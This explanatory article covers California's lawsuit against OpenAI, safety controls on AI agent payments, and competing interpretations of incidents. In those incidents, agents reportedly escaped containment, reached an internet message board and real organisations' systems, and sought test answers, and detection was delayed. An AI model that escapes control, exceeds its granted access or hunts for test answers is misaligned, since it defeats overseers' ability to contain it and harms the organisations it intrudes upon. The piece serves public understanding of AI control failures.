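California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about its safety and created a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI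 replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

### Permission to spend

Companies have begun to give AI agents authorized ways to spend money. In September 2025 OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced a way to buy things inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's announcement, the customer confirms each purchase. Stripe's documentation describes a payment token that lets the agent pay without needing the card number. The token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time.

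Google published its Agent Payments Protocol the same month. It also covers purchases that an agent makes while the customer is away. The customer signs a digital mandate in advance with conditions such as a price limit, and the agent may buy when an offer meets them. In February 2026 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced wallets for agents, with limits on what an agent can spend per transaction and per session.

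Under the first arrangement a person approves every purchase, while under the other two a person can approve a budget and leave the rest to the agent. The money still belongs to the customer, who can withdraw permission. Suppose a million people each give a shopping agent a limit of $300. A criminal who deceived one agent could waste at most $300, but a flaw that let him deceive all of them would put $300 million at risk. Shops could cancel many of the orders, and customers could dispute card charges. Payments from a cryptocurrency wallet would be much harder to reverse.

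### Two readings of the incidents

People who already worried about an AI takeover see the July attack as strong evidence for their view. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

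Others think OpenAI ran dangerous tests carelessly. Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" and dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and the internet, but the people who dealt with the security problem in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That argument fits Narayanan and Kapoor's case for restricting and monitoring software, but the incident also shows that a leading AI company did not restrict and monitor its own agents well.

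Both readings fit the facts, because the attack required both a capable model and weak safeguards. The agents' access is growing. Within a few months, models went from finishing a simulated attack for the first time to entering the systems of real organisations. Their control over computers has grown too. No agent is known to have directed a bank's money, moved goods or made an official do anything in any of these incidents.

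That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents were looking for test answers and information. If an agent had stolen money and failed to keep it, that would be better evidence of the obstacles. Both sides should worry about the delays in detection. An agent looking for money could have done a lot in the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident, although it would have needed a different target, because that portal does not handle payments to individuals.
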